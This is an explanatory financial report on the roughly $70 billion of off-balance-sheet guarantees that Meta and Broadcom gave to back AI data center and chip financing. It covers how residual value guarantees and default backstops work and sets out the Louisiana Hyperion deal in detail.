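# The $70 billion of off-balance-sheet guarantees behind AI infrastructure debt, August 2026

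## What is the $70 billion, and which companies carry it?

By August 2026, Meta and Broadcom, a designer of custom AI chips, had together given lenders about $70 billion of guarantees without counting them as debt on their own balance sheets. These guarantees support borrowing for AI infrastructure. The largest AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars each, and technology companies increasingly pay for them with borrowed money. The borrower is often a separate company that exists to own one campus or one batch of chips. To reassure lenders, a large company guarantees that if the assets turn out to be worth less than the lenders are owed, it will pay some or all of the difference.

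Bloomberg reported on 15 August 2026 that the $70 billion was making bond investors uneasy. The fullest retelling is 龙's *AI债务狂潮背后* ("Behind the AI Debt Frenzy"), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It describes the $70 billion as 幽灵负债 ("phantom liabilities") that attract little notice in ordinary times and may fall due at the worst moment. Modern Action's *Wall Street Considers Risks of AI Company Financing* (2026), a short news digest in English, uses the phrase "shadow credit backstops", which may be closer to Bloomberg's wording.

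The critics 龙 quotes are professional lenders and credit analysts: Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at the bond firm DoubleLine; Brian Gelfand, co-head of global credit at the asset manager TCW; and analysts at the research firm CreditSights. Roughly, they worry about when a promise that costs the guarantor almost nothing in a boom becomes a real loss. John Lloyd, who runs corporate credit at Janus Henderson, thought the worry was overdone. It began before Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a $500 billion financing partnership that same month, but the announcement increased it because Nvidia said it might start giving similar support to its own customers.

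### Why the borrowing happens, and why through other companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known in the industry as hyperscalers, run the largest cloud data centers. According to forecasts in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026), they will spend a combined $800 billion or so in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. They are very profitable, and for years their earnings could cover most of what they built. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that the hyperscalers' capital spending has grown well beyond its usual level and that they are borrowing to pay for a rising share of it. They sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025.

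Borrowing grew again in 2026, though estimates of the amount vary with what they include. S&P Global counted $225 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia by late July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) gives a Goldman Sachs estimate of $489 billion for AI-related bonds and loans from all companies worldwide in the year so far, against $322 billion for the whole of 2025. The article also gives an S&P Global Market Intelligence count of nearly $302 billion for the five hyperscalers alone through 22 July, which includes new shares as well as debt and so does not contradict the $225 billion.

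The price of insurance against a hyperscaler's default rose, especially for companies with weaker credit ratings. The BIS attributed the rise to the amount of new debt and to doubt about whether the projects will pay off. Besides issuing ordinary bonds, the hyperscalers turned to arrangements in which someone else does the borrowing.

The borrower is usually a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company whose only business is to borrow money and own particular assets, here data centers or chips. In the chip arrangement that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes, the SPV borrows money, buys chips, leases them to a company that needs computing power, and repays its lenders from the rent. Some lenders may hold senior debt, which the SPV repays before other claims and which therefore has a lower yield. Others take the first losses and earn a higher yield in return. Data center campuses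 are financed in much the same way, with buildings in place of chips.

Much of the money comes from insurers and pension funds. They owe annuities and retirement benefits decades into the future, so they look for assets that produce cash over a similar period. Fortune (2026) describes private-credit and infrastructure managers as the middlemen who turn a data center into debt that these institutions can hold. Many of these institutions need the debt to be investment grade (rated BBB- or Baa3 or higher), a rating that an SPV with one tenant and one type of asset can have trouble getting on its own.

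### What a guarantee adds

The SPV owes the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders can seek repayment from the SPV's assets, which can be leased again or sold. They have no general claim on the technology company's other income unless a contract, such as a guarantee, gives them one.

Without a guarantee, a senior lender loses money if the tenant stops paying and the assets then bring in less than the remaining debt. If a guarantee covers that gap, the guarantor must also be unable to pay before the lender loses money. When the guarantor is a large and profitable company, lenders treat that as unlikely and accept a lower interest rate. Much of the investors' argument depends on how unlikely it is once the tenant has stopped paying and the assets have fallen short. In the Broadcom deal, according to 龙, the guarantee gave the senior debt its investment-grade rating and lowered the cost of the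 financing.

The guarantor also benefits. Broadcom sells chips to a customer that might otherwise have paid more for credit, and Meta can use a campus without borrowing its whole cost in its own name.

Meta and Broadcom carry different risks, which the single $70 billion figure doesn't show. Meta is the tenant of the data centers whose value it guarantees, so its own decision to leave can trigger a payment. Broadcom is the supplier, and its exposure depends on whether its customer keeps paying the rent. Meta's deals use a residual value guarantee (RVG), a promise to pay, usually up to a cap, if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount or than the debt still owed on it. The press also calls Broadcom's promise an RVG, but in its quarterly report for the period to 3 May 2026, Broadcom calls it a "backstop" for the customer's lease obligations.

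### "Off-balance-sheet" and "contingent"

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. An ordinary bond goes on it immediately because the company must repay it. A guarantee is a contingent liability, which means the company must pay only if some uncertain event happens. US accounting rules, as 龙 summarizes them, generally require a company to record such a liability on the balance sheet when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Otherwise, disclosing it in the notes to the accounts is enough.

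Meta applied this test to its Louisiana data center in its first-quarter 2026 report. It judged payments under the guarantee "not probable" and recorded no liability. The SPV's own borrowing stays off Meta's balance sheet because Meta does not treat the venture that owns the campus as a company it controls.

An off-balance-sheet obligation is not among a company's recorded assets or liabilities, but it can still be public. Meta and Broadcom each published the size of their guarantees in notes that any bond investor can read. The guarantees become debts of Meta or Broadcom only if somebody has the right to call on them. Both words therefore overstate the case in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's headline about "hidden debts".

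### The three deals

Al Bayan's *70 ملياراً من «الديون الخفية» تقلق مستثمري سندات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) breaks down the $70 billion and credits the breakdown to Bloomberg. Two of the three deals, Beignet and Sopaipilla, are Meta's. Broadcom arranged the third, Big Sky, for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The last column below shows how much debt each deal reportedly raised, which is different from the amount guaranteed.

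| Deal | Guarantor | Assets | Amount in the $70 billion | Share of the sum | Debt raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beignet | Meta | Data center campus, Louisiana | about $28 billion | 40% | about $27 billion |
| Sopaipilla | Meta | Data center campus, El Paso, Texas | about $13 billion | 19% | about $12.5 billion |
| Big Sky | Broadcom | Custom AI chips for Anthropic | about $29 billion | 41% | about $35 billion |
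| Total | | | about $70 billion | 100% | about $74.5 billion |

Meta carries about $41 billion, or 59% of the total, and Broadcom carries the other 41%. Meta's share consists of guarantees on buildings that it plans to use itself, although most of the coverage was about chip companies backing their customers' purchases.

Accounts differ on the size of individual deals. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Beignet Investor LLC, a joint venture of Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl, raised $27 billion in October 2025 by selling 144A bonds, which issuers can sell to large institutions without registering them with the US securities regulator. That sum is easily confused with the cost of developing the Louisiana campus, which Meta also estimates at $27 billion. Meta put the El Paso debt financing at $12.5 billion when it announced the venture with the asset manager BlackRock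 in July 2026, while Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the sale, put the offering at $12.6 billion. The accounts differ most on Big Sky, which 龙 describes as a $35 billion debt deal and Al Bayan as a deal of about $29 billion.

The companies' own documents mostly explain the $70 billion figure. Meta reports guarantees with a combined threshold of about $28 billion in Louisiana and a threshold of about $13 billion for El Paso. Broadcom discloses a backstop, signed on 8 June 2026, with a "maximum exposure of $29 billion". These amounts match the breakdown and add up to $70 billion. The debt raised is about $74.5 billion, so the $70 billion figure probably refers to the guarantees rather than the debt.

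The $70 billion is therefore probably the most the guarantors could have to pay, not the amount the three borrowers raised. This is an inference. Al Bayan presents the three numbers as the sizes of the deals, and Wallstreetcn calls the total "debt" in its summary line and a "guarantee structure" in the article. Matching the numbers to the filings also depends on two identifications that the filings don't make. Broadcom doesn't name its customer, but press accounts identify it as Anthropic. Al Bayan gives no location for Sopaipilla, but it is probably in El Paso, because the size of the guarantee there fits and Meta's Louisiana campus is already accounted for.

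On this reading, Meta's thresholds start slightly above the borrowing in both deals, while Broadcom's cap is about 83% of the $35 billion in debt. Some of that debt is therefore not covered by Broadcom's guarantee, even at its peak.

### Where Nvidia comes in

The three deals account for the full $70 billion, and none includes a guarantee from Nvidia. Some summaries give the impression that Nvidia carries part of the sum. Al Bayan describes the company as central to these arrangements, and 龙 says the structure lets "chip giants such as Nvidia and Broadcom" back customers' debts.

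By then, Nvidia had announced a plan for six Wall Street firms to assemble more than $500 billion for its customers' projects. In the wording Axios quotes, Nvidia "may" in some cases support the residual value of up to 25% of an opportunity, after looking at each project separately. Neither the $500 billion nor a quarter of it belongs in a count of guarantees that Meta and Broadcom had already given.

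### How big the sum is, and what it measures

The $70 billion is modest next to the AI boom as a whole, at about 9% of what the five hyperscalers were on course to spend in 2026. It is also far smaller than the Federal Reserve's figure of $3 trillion for commitments that do not appear as debt on technology companies' balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that figure in November in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The $3 trillion covers seven companies and includes leases and purchase contracts as well as guarantees.

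The $70 billion looks larger next to the guarantors' own accounts. Meta's $41 billion of guarantees equals about 70% of its recorded long-term debt at the end of March 2026, which was $58.75 billion of bonds. It also held $57.8 billion of marketable securities, enough to cover the guarantees in full. Broadcom's $29 billion cap is a little under three times the $10.5 billion of cash its operations generated in the quarter to 3 May. Both companies could have met these guarantees from the resources they had in the spring of 2026, but it is less clear whether they could do so as easily in a slump.

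The $70 billion is the maximum exposure, not a forecast of losses. Meta would pay the entire $28 billion in Louisiana only if it left the campus while the guarantee was still at its full level, the other contractual conditions were met, and the property was worth nothing. The property would have to be worthless because Meta can owe at most the shortfall between the threshold and the property's fair value at that time. If Broadcom's customer defaults, Broadcom can reduce what it owes by taking over the lease or having the racks of chips sold.

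Calculating an expected loss also requires the probability that lenders call on the guarantees and the share of the guaranteed amount that the assets would recover. Neither Wallstreetcn nor Al Bayan reports an estimate of either. For illustration, if there were a 5% chance that all three guarantees fell due at their maximum, and the assets recovered half of the guaranteed amount, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.5 × $70 billion, or $1.75 billion. The loss if the guarantees did fall due would be $35 billion. A shareholder might care mostly about the expected loss, but a bondholder has more reason to look at the $35 billion, because bondholders gain nothing extra when things go well.

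The figure is probably somewhat too high even as a maximum, because it adds three peak exposures that may not occur at the same time. Broadcom's exposure rises as the racks go into service, then falls as the customer pays rent over five-year terms. Meta's Louisiana leases begin in 2029 with initial terms of four years, so unless they end early, Meta's first renewal decision comes in 2033. Most of Broadcom's backstop should be gone by then, unless the racks arrive very late. The figure also leaves out other ways Meta could lose money on the Louisiana campus. Meta puts its maximum exposure to that venture at $45.99 billion once it adds its ownership stake, its lease commitments and the funding it still has to provide.

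## How does a residual value guarantee work?

Residual value guarantees come from ordinary leasing. A company that leases out a car, a machine or an aircraft collects rent for some years and then gets back a used asset, so its profit depends partly on what that asset is then worth. If someone with money guarantees that it will be worth at least a certain amount, the company can charge less rent or borrow more against the asset. Either the tenant or an outsider can give the guarantee, according to a staff paper from the IASB, which writes international accounting standards.

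Under the federal rule in LegalFix's *§ 714.5*, a US credit union (a member-owned lender) that leases out goods and counts on a used value above 25% of their original cost needs a financially capable party to guarantee the excess. On a $30,000 car with an expected used value of $12,000, that means a guarantee for $4,500. The rule explicitly allows the manufacturer to give it, so the idea of a manufacturer guaranteeing the used value of its own product is not new. The AI deals are far larger, though, and nobody has much experience of what their assets sell for second-hand.

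### From the loan to the guarantee

An SPV usually pays for its campus or chips with loans and some of its owners' money, and relies on the tenant's rent to pay its lenders. In most chip deals, the rent covers the interest and repays the loan in stages. If the tenant leaves or stops paying, the SPV looks for another tenant or sells the asset. If the proceeds fall short, the guarantor covers the gap, up to any cap in the contract.

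Lenders hope the rent will be enough. The rating agency KBRA argues in *AI Credit* that the credit quality of such debt depends less on the hardware alone than on how durable the cash flow is. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) that lawyers design SPVs to be legally separate and "bankruptcy remote", so that if the technology company fails, its other creditors cannot take the SPV's assets. That protection could fail if a court decided that the technology company had only pledged the assets to the SPV and never truly sold them.

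The contracts behind the $70 billion differ in what triggers a payment. Meta's guarantees apply when a lease ends, and Broadcom's applies when a customer defaults.

### When a lease ends

In the lease-end form, the guarantor is usually the tenant. The contract sets an agreed value for the asset, and if the tenant ends the lease or declines to renew it, the payment is:

```
payment = min(cap, max(0, agreed value − market value))
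```

The "max" means the guarantor pays nothing if the asset is worth more than the agreed value. The "min" limits the payment to the cap. Some contracts need no separate cap, because a building can't be worth less than zero, so the payment can't exceed the agreed value.

The tenant's payment doesn't depend on how much the SPV owes. Suppose a campus has an agreed value of $10 billion and a market value of $7 billion when the tenant leaves. The tenant pays the $3 billion difference. If the SPV owes $9 billion, the lenders are repaid in full and the owners keep $1 billion. If it owes $11 billion, $1 billion of the debt is left uncovered. The guarantee fully protects the lenders only if the agreed value stays at or above the remaining debt, and in Meta's deals both are meant to fall over time.

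The formula also depends on the campus's market value, which an appraiser has to estimate just after the only tenant has left, when there may be hardly any buyers for such a huge, specialized site. Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over guarantees and similar supports that fail to take effect when lenders need them, and a disputed appraisal seems a plausible cause.

These guarantees exist because tenants want shorter leases. According to the property news site Bisnow, leases to hyperscalers typically run for at least 10 years, while Meta's initial term in Louisiana is four years. The rating agency Moody's explains that AI equipment typically has a useful life of only four to six years, so tenants ask for shorter terms with options to renew (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). A landlord whose building is meant to last decades then needs some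 other assurance. Meta (2025) described its Louisiana guarantee as a way to "balance this optionality in a cost-efficient manner".

Because the tenant decides whether to leave, it has some control over whether it pays. Take the campus above, where leaving would cost $3 billion. Suppose another four years there would cost $4 billion in rent, and similar space elsewhere would cost $2.5 billion. Without the guarantee, the tenant would move to save $1.5 billion, but the $3 billion payment outweighs that saving, so it stays and keeps paying rent. If the tenant has no use for any such space, however, it leaves, because paying $3 billion to go is cheaper than paying $4 billion for an idle campus. A large payment therefore seems most likely when the tenant has little need for the building and other companies don't want it much either.

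### When a customer defaults

In the default form, the guarantor is typically a supplier that wants its customer to be able to lease its products. The payment depends on the debt:

```
payment = min(cap, max(0, debt outstanding − recovery))
```

"Recovery" is whatever the SPV gets by selling the asset or leasing it again. In another invented example, an SPV borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays $2 billion a year from the rent. The chips' manufacturer guarantees the debt, with a cap of $2.5 billion. After two years the customer defaults, with $6 billion of debt remaining.

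If the SPV recovers $5 billion, the manufacturer pays the $1 billion shortfall and the lenders lose nothing. If it recovers only $2 billion, the shortfall is $4 billion. The manufacturer pays the full $2.5 billion it guaranteed, and the lenders lose the other $1.5 billion.

Now suppose the customer defaults after four years. Only $2 billion of debt remains, so if the lenders recover $2 billion from the chips, the manufacturer pays nothing. If the chips were worthless, the manufacturer would owe $2 billion, which is within the cap, so the lenders would still lose nothing. This gradual repayment, or amortization, is the main reason a guarantee on chips becomes safer with age.

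But chips lose value over the same years, and will probably sell for much less at four years old than at two. The guarantor's risk depends on whether the debt falls faster than the price of the chips. The table below extends the example, assuming the chips cost $10 billion and the SPV sells them at market value. It excludes interest and selling costs.

| Years before default | Debt remaining | Most the guarantor could pay | Payment if chips lose 25% of their value each year | Payment if chips lose 40% of their value each year |
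|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $0 | $1.8 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $2.0 billion | $0 | $0.7 billion |

If the chips lose 25% of their value a year, repayment soon overtakes the fall in value, and the guarantor faces little risk after the second year. If they lose 40% a year, the guarantor would pay most if the default came after two years, because at first the chips lose value faster than the SPV repays the loan. The maximum payment barely changes until the fourth year, so it isn't a good guide to how the risk is changing. In a real deal, the owners' money or junior debt would often absorb part of these losses before the guarantor had to pay.

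Taking over the customer's lease, as Broadcom can do, may cost a guarantor less than selling the chips, but only if somebody still wants the computing power. In the example, the customer defaults after two years, and the SPV needs $2 billion a year for three more years. If the guarantor takes over the lease and finds a new customer who pays $1.6 billion a year, it has to add $0.4 billion a year, or $1.2 billion in total. A hurried sale of the same chips for $4 billion would cost it $2 billion immediately.

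### What a cap of 25% can mean

The hypothetical cap in the example is 25% of the original loan, the same percentage as in Nvidia's announcement. Outsiders have described Nvidia's possible support in two incompatible ways. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of research by the bank Barclays, Nvidia would guarantee no more than 25% of an SPV's senior debt, which is close to the capped guarantee in the example. Pinsent Masons describes a promise that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value.

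If Nvidia promised that chips costing $10 billion would keep 25% of their value, it would pay only once they were worth less than $2.5 billion. In the two-year default with a recovery of $5 billion, Nvidia would pay nothing and the lenders would lose $1 billion. With a recovery of $2 billion, Nvidia would pay $0.5 billion and the lenders would lose $3.5 billion. Nvidia would pay at most $2.5 billion under either contract, but a promise about the chips' remaining value protects lenders much less. A headline percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the payment formula.

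### Why this amounts to selling a put option

A put option is a right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price. In an example from the accounting firm PwC, a manufacturer sells a machine for $200,000 and lets the buyer sell it back five years later for $150,000. If the machine is then worth $90,000, the buyer will sell it back, and the manufacturer will lose $60,000. If it is worth $170,000, the buyer will keep it or sell it to somebody else.

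A lease-end guarantee pays out like a put option whose strike price is the agreed value. In a default guarantee, the strike price is the remaining debt, so it falls with each repayment. CreditSights analysts quoted by 龙 compared Nvidia's proposed support to selling a put. The valuation firm Kroll says practitioners typically value debt guarantees with put-option formulas, treating the guarantor as the option's seller.

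Like an option, a guarantee becomes more expensive when the future price of the chips is more uncertain, even if the average expected price stays the same. Suppose a default comes when $6 billion of debt remains. If the chips will certainly fetch $6 billion, the guarantor pays nothing. If they are equally likely to fetch $4 billion or $8 billion, the average is still $6 billion, but the guarantor would pay $2 billion in the first case and get nothing back in the second, for an average payment of $1 billion. So a guarantor cannot estimate its cost from the most likely price of used chips alone.

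The value of the guarantee also depends on the gap between the strike price and the current market price. S&P gave no weight to Meta's Louisiana guarantee when it calculated Meta's debt because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). The guarantee is therefore an "out of the money" put, meaning the price has to fall some way before the holder can gain anything by exercising it. Such a put can still be worth a good deal if it lasts for many years, because the price has more time to fall.

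A residual value guarantee is like a put option, except that the holder can't use it when the price is low unless the tenant has left or defaulted. This makes it cheaper than an ordinary put with the same strike price. How much cheaper depends on how often defaults and low prices happen together, and a slump in demand for AI computing could cause both.

Sellers of ordinary options receive a fee, called a premium, but companies that guarantee AI debt may be compensated in another form. Google backed the lease payments of the cloud company Fluidstack so that the data center developer TeraWulf could borrow, and in return it received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf, according to Quinn Emanuel. Barclays expects Nvidia to get a share of the rent on the chips it supports once that rent passes a set hourly rate. Meta's premium is mostly the freedom to leave its lease. The finance paper *Valuation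 of asset leasing contracts* analyzes a standard operating lease as an option on further options, because the tenant can decide at each payment date whether to continue. In those terms, Meta has acquired a series of options to continue or leave the lease and paid for them partly by selling a put.

### The effect on ratings and interest rates

If a strong company guarantees all of a senior loan, a rating agency can give the debt a rating close to the guarantor's own. If the guarantee is capped at a low amount, the lenders still depend heavily on the asset, so the rating should improve less.

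In Broadcom's deal, the guarantee let senior lenders charge a rate close to what Broadcom pays, according to Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's business school. He argues in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that the senior notes are a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes a claim on the chips. This probably oversimplifies slightly, since the tenant's rent should repay the senior notes if all goes well. But it explains why a senior lender might study Broadcom's accounts more closely than the price of used chips.

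S&P rates Meta's Louisiana debt A+, well inside investment grade. Fortune (2025) attributes the rating to Meta's backing, and Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) attributes a bidding war among lenders to the guarantee. Even so, the debt yielded 6.58% when the SPV issued it, which Fortune considered closer to junk-bond yields. Investors evidently didn't treat the debt like an ordinary Meta bond. They may have wanted extra yield because the structure was new and complicated, or because only one agency had rated the debt.

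It is hard to tell how much a guarantee lowers a loan's interest rate. According to Quinn Emanuel, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, paid an average of about 11% on a $7.5 billion loan secured on its chips and customer contracts, while TeraWulf's bonds paid 7.75% with Google backing the tenant's lease. TeraWulf's bonds still had a junk rating. The loans also differ in date, borrower and asset, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure what a guarantee is worth. Small changes in rate do matter on loans this large, since one percentage point on $27 billion is $270 million a year.

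### What each party gains

A guarantee protects the lenders and also helps the SPV's owners, who can borrow more cheaply and put in less of their own money. The tenant benefits if the SPV passes on some of the saving as lower rent.

A supplier that gives a guarantee gains a sale. If the manufacturer in the invented example earns a gross profit of 50% on its $10 billion of chips, it makes $5 billion, twice the most it could pay under the guarantee. It therefore comes out ahead even in the worst case, provided the customer couldn't have bought the chips without the guarantee. If the customer would have bought them anyway, the manufacturer has taken on the risk without gaining a sale.

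With a larger cap, a guarantee payment could exceed the gross profit on the chips. Broadcom's 83% cap would come to $8.3 billion on a $10 billion loan. Its gross margin, including its very profitable software business, was 69% in the quarter to 3 May 2026. At that margin, $10 billion of chips would earn a gross profit of $6.9 billion. This comparison is rough because the margin on the racks in the deal may be lower and the cap applies only at the peak.

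The guarantee moves risk from lenders to the guarantor without making the chips or buildings more valuable. This can make sense for everyone if the guarantor knows the asset better than the lenders do or can more easily find a new user for it. A chip company arguably has both advantages, but it also tends to be short of money in the same slump that hurts its customers.

### A building and a batch of chips

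Buildings and chips need different guarantees because their debt lasts for different lengths of time. Barclays estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center in 2026 costs about $15 billion without computing equipment, plus $35 billion for the equipment. Meta's 1-gigawatt El Paso campus is in line with the $15 billion estimate, with a budget of about $14 billion for buildings, power, cooling and connections. The chips, which lose value fastest, are a separate expense.

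Chip loans usually run for about five years, so the rent can repay the whole debt before the chips are obsolete. A default guarantee covers the risk that the customer stops paying partway through. After the final payment, the chips' value no longer matters to the lenders.

For a building, four years of rent isn't nearly enough to repay the debt. Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for its initial leases in Louisiana, while the guarantees start at about $28 billion. Even if the SPV put all of that rent towards its debt, more than half of the guaranteed amount would remain uncovered. The lenders are counting on Meta to renew or on somebody else to want the campus. Because Meta could leave without breaking its leases and the lenders would still be exposed, its guarantee covers a lawful departure as well as a default. The guarantee also has to last much longer, and runs for 16 years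 in both Louisiana and El Paso.

A building should hold its value better than the hardware inside it. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, argues that scarce electricity and ready sites can remain valuable even when the hardware needs replacing. Quinn Emanuel is less confident about the buildings, because their cooling, power systems and layout are designed for AI chips, and converting them to other uses is expensive. If demand for AI computing fell, a campus might be worth little more than its land and power connection, and its owner couldn't move it to a place with more demand.

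Chips can be moved, but estimates of how long they stay valuable vary a lot. Hepp writes that faster chips displace them every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. Nvidia's evidence that they hold their value longer, according to Pinsent Masons, is that customers still use its six-year-old A100 chips commercially and that rents for newer chips have risen. This evidence comes from a company that sells chips and from a period of very strong demand. By October 2026, banks and investors valued the chips lower than Nvidia did, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

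The type of chip also matters. Many companies can use Nvidia's general-purpose chips, so an SPV that repossessed them would have a fairly wide choice of new customers. Fewer companies are set up to use Broadcom's custom chips. These chips also have no mature second-hand market like the one for aircraft, where lenders can look up what similar planes have sold for, so a lender to Broadcom's customer has to rely more on the guarantee.

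## What has Meta guaranteed in Louisiana and Texas?

Meta has guaranteed the value of two data center campuses, with thresholds that start at about $28 billion in Louisiana and $13 billion in El Paso, Texas. The El Paso deal came second and has most of the same terms.

### The Hyperion venture

Meta is building the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. On 21 October 2025 it announced that it had put the project into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and they agreed to split the development cost of about $27 billion in the same proportions. Meta manages the construction and will be the tenant.

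Meta had already started building, so it contributed land and unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took about $3 billion out. That $3 billion was probably a refund of part of Meta's contribution rather than a profit. If $7 billion bought 80% of the venture, the other 20% was worth about $1.75 billion, so Meta must have contributed roughly $4.75 billion of assets before taking out the $3 billion. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists the book value of its stake at the end of 2025 as $1.83 billion, close to the estimated $1.75 billion.

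Most of the money on Blue Owl's side is borrowed. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) reports that Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion of bonds for a campus of about 2 gigawatts. AI CERTs, a certification company, says $2.2 billion of equity was raised alongside the bonds, which would be about 7% of the total.

The financing for Blue Owl's 80% stake came to more than the whole campus costs, though Blue Owl's share of the development cost is only $21.6 billion. The rest of the money probably pays interest during construction. Interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year and Meta's rent doesn't start until 2029, so roughly $6.5 billion of interest comes due before then.

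Accounts differ on who owns Beignet. *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on S&P's analysis, says that Blue Owl's funds and Meta own Beignet 80/20, and that Beignet owns Laidley, the company that will own the campus. Meta's announcement describes the bonds as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised, which suggests instead that Beignet belongs to Blue Owl's funds and holds their 80% share of the venture. The difference matters because Meta gave its guarantee to the venture, so any payment has to pass from the venture to Beignet before it reaches the bondholders.

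### The bonds and their price

The bonds mature in 2049 and yielded 6.58% at issue. The bond manager PIMCO was the main buyer that Meta named. Fortune reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

Nine days after announcing the venture, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in its own name, including 20-year bonds that paid about 5.5%. Beignet's lenders got roughly one percentage point more, for debt that depends largely on the same company. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on the Louisiana financing, groups it with deals where the bond "tracks the tenant's own credit". That seems right for the rating, which is close to Meta's, but not for the yield.

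Clifford Chance's description of this group also includes a lease that runs until the bonds mature. In Louisiana, the lease will last that long only if Meta renews every time it can.

### The leases

Meta's leases start in 2029, on 1 June according to findvalue23. The initial terms last four years, and the rent for them totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can then renew the leases, up to a total of 20 years including the initial terms. If it always renews, the leases end in 2049, the year the bonds mature.

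Meta also carries much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, it owes full rent even if the campus is late, though it gets credits that it recoups over time. It also covers any construction costs above 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the owners would share the first $1.35 billion of an overrun and Meta would pay the rest. These promises are separate from the $28 billion guarantee and protect bondholders in the years before that guarantee can pay out.

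### What would make Meta pay

Meta owes money under the guarantee only if it terminates a lease or declines to renew it, and the property is then worth less than its threshold. "Certain other conditions", which Meta doesn't list in its quarterly report, must also be met.

Meta sets a threshold for each leased property, and the $28 billion is the sum of those thresholds. Meta could therefore leave one building, keep the others, and owe only the shortfall on the one it left. A partial payment like this is perhaps more likely than a payment on the whole campus.

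The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations and the bonds last for about 20, but this probably doesn't leave much of a gap in bondholders' protection. Meta leases in four-year terms and can decline to renew in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. The guarantee appears to cover all four dates. If Meta renews in 2045, it must pay rent until 2049, when the bonds fall due, and that rent should cover the period after the guarantee ends.

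Meta discloses that the threshold "decreases over time" but not how fast. The table below roughly estimates the decline. It assumes that Beignet repays $27.3 billion at 6.58% in 20 equal annual payments, like a mortgage, and that the threshold stays slightly above the remaining debt, as it does at the start.

| Meta leaves in | Debt remaining | Threshold | Meta's payment if the campus is worth half the threshold |
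|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | $24.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 2037 | $20.3 billion | $20.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 2041 | $15.1 billion | $15.5 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | $8.7 billion | $4.4 billion |

The assumed repayments are about $2.5 billion a year, which the rent of $3.1 billion would cover. The debt shrinks slowly at first because most of each early payment is interest. On these assumptions, Meta's maximum exposure would still be almost $25 billion when it could first leave.

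Meta reports a maximum exposure to the venture of $45.99 billion, including roughly $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute to construction. The total somewhat overstates the worst case, because the threshold would have fallen by the time Meta had paid all the initial rent and could leave.

### If Meta leaves in 2033

Suppose Meta gives up the whole campus in 2033, and an appraiser values it at $12.4 billion, half the threshold in the table. Meta pays the venture the other $12.4 billion. If the venture sells the campus at the appraised value, it has $24.8 billion, enough to repay the $24.2 billion of bonds and leave about $0.6 billion for the owners.

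As long as Meta can pay and the conditions are met, a lower valuation of the campus increases Meta's payment without reducing what the bondholders receive. If the campus were worth nothing, Meta would pay the full $24.8 billion.

The bondholders could still lose money if the campus sells for less than its estimated value, because Meta's payment is based on the estimate and not on the sale price. If the campus sold for 10% less than the appraisal, the venture would have about $23.6 billion, and the bondholders would be about $0.6 billion short.

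The other possible loss comes from Meta's 20% stake in the venture. If Meta took a fifth of the $24.8 billion, less than $20 billion would reach Beignet, and the bondholders would be more than $4 billion short. The bonds are unlikely to have received an A+ rating on those terms, so the contracts probably require the debt to be paid before Meta's share. But Meta's public description of the guarantee doesn't cover the order of payment.

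Meta would probably stay in this case unless demand for computing had collapsed. Leaving in 2033 would cost it $12.4 billion, almost exactly what another four years would cost at the initial rent. But staying wouldn't end the guarantee. If the campus were still worth $12.4 billion in 2037, Meta would have to pay $8.4 billion to leave then. Staying until 2037 would therefore cost $20.7 billion, $8.3 billion more than leaving in 2033. Meta should stay if it expects four years' use of a 2-gigawatt campus to be worth more than that difference.

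Meta's plans for the surrounding site also make an early departure less likely. In July 2026 it announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, at a total cost of more than $50 billion. Meta alone owns the expansion, according to Quartz (2026), and running a large campus next door would give it good reason to keep the first part. If Meta did want to leave, however, it might have spare capacity of its own on the same site, and the venture would have to compete with Meta for a tenant.

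### El Paso

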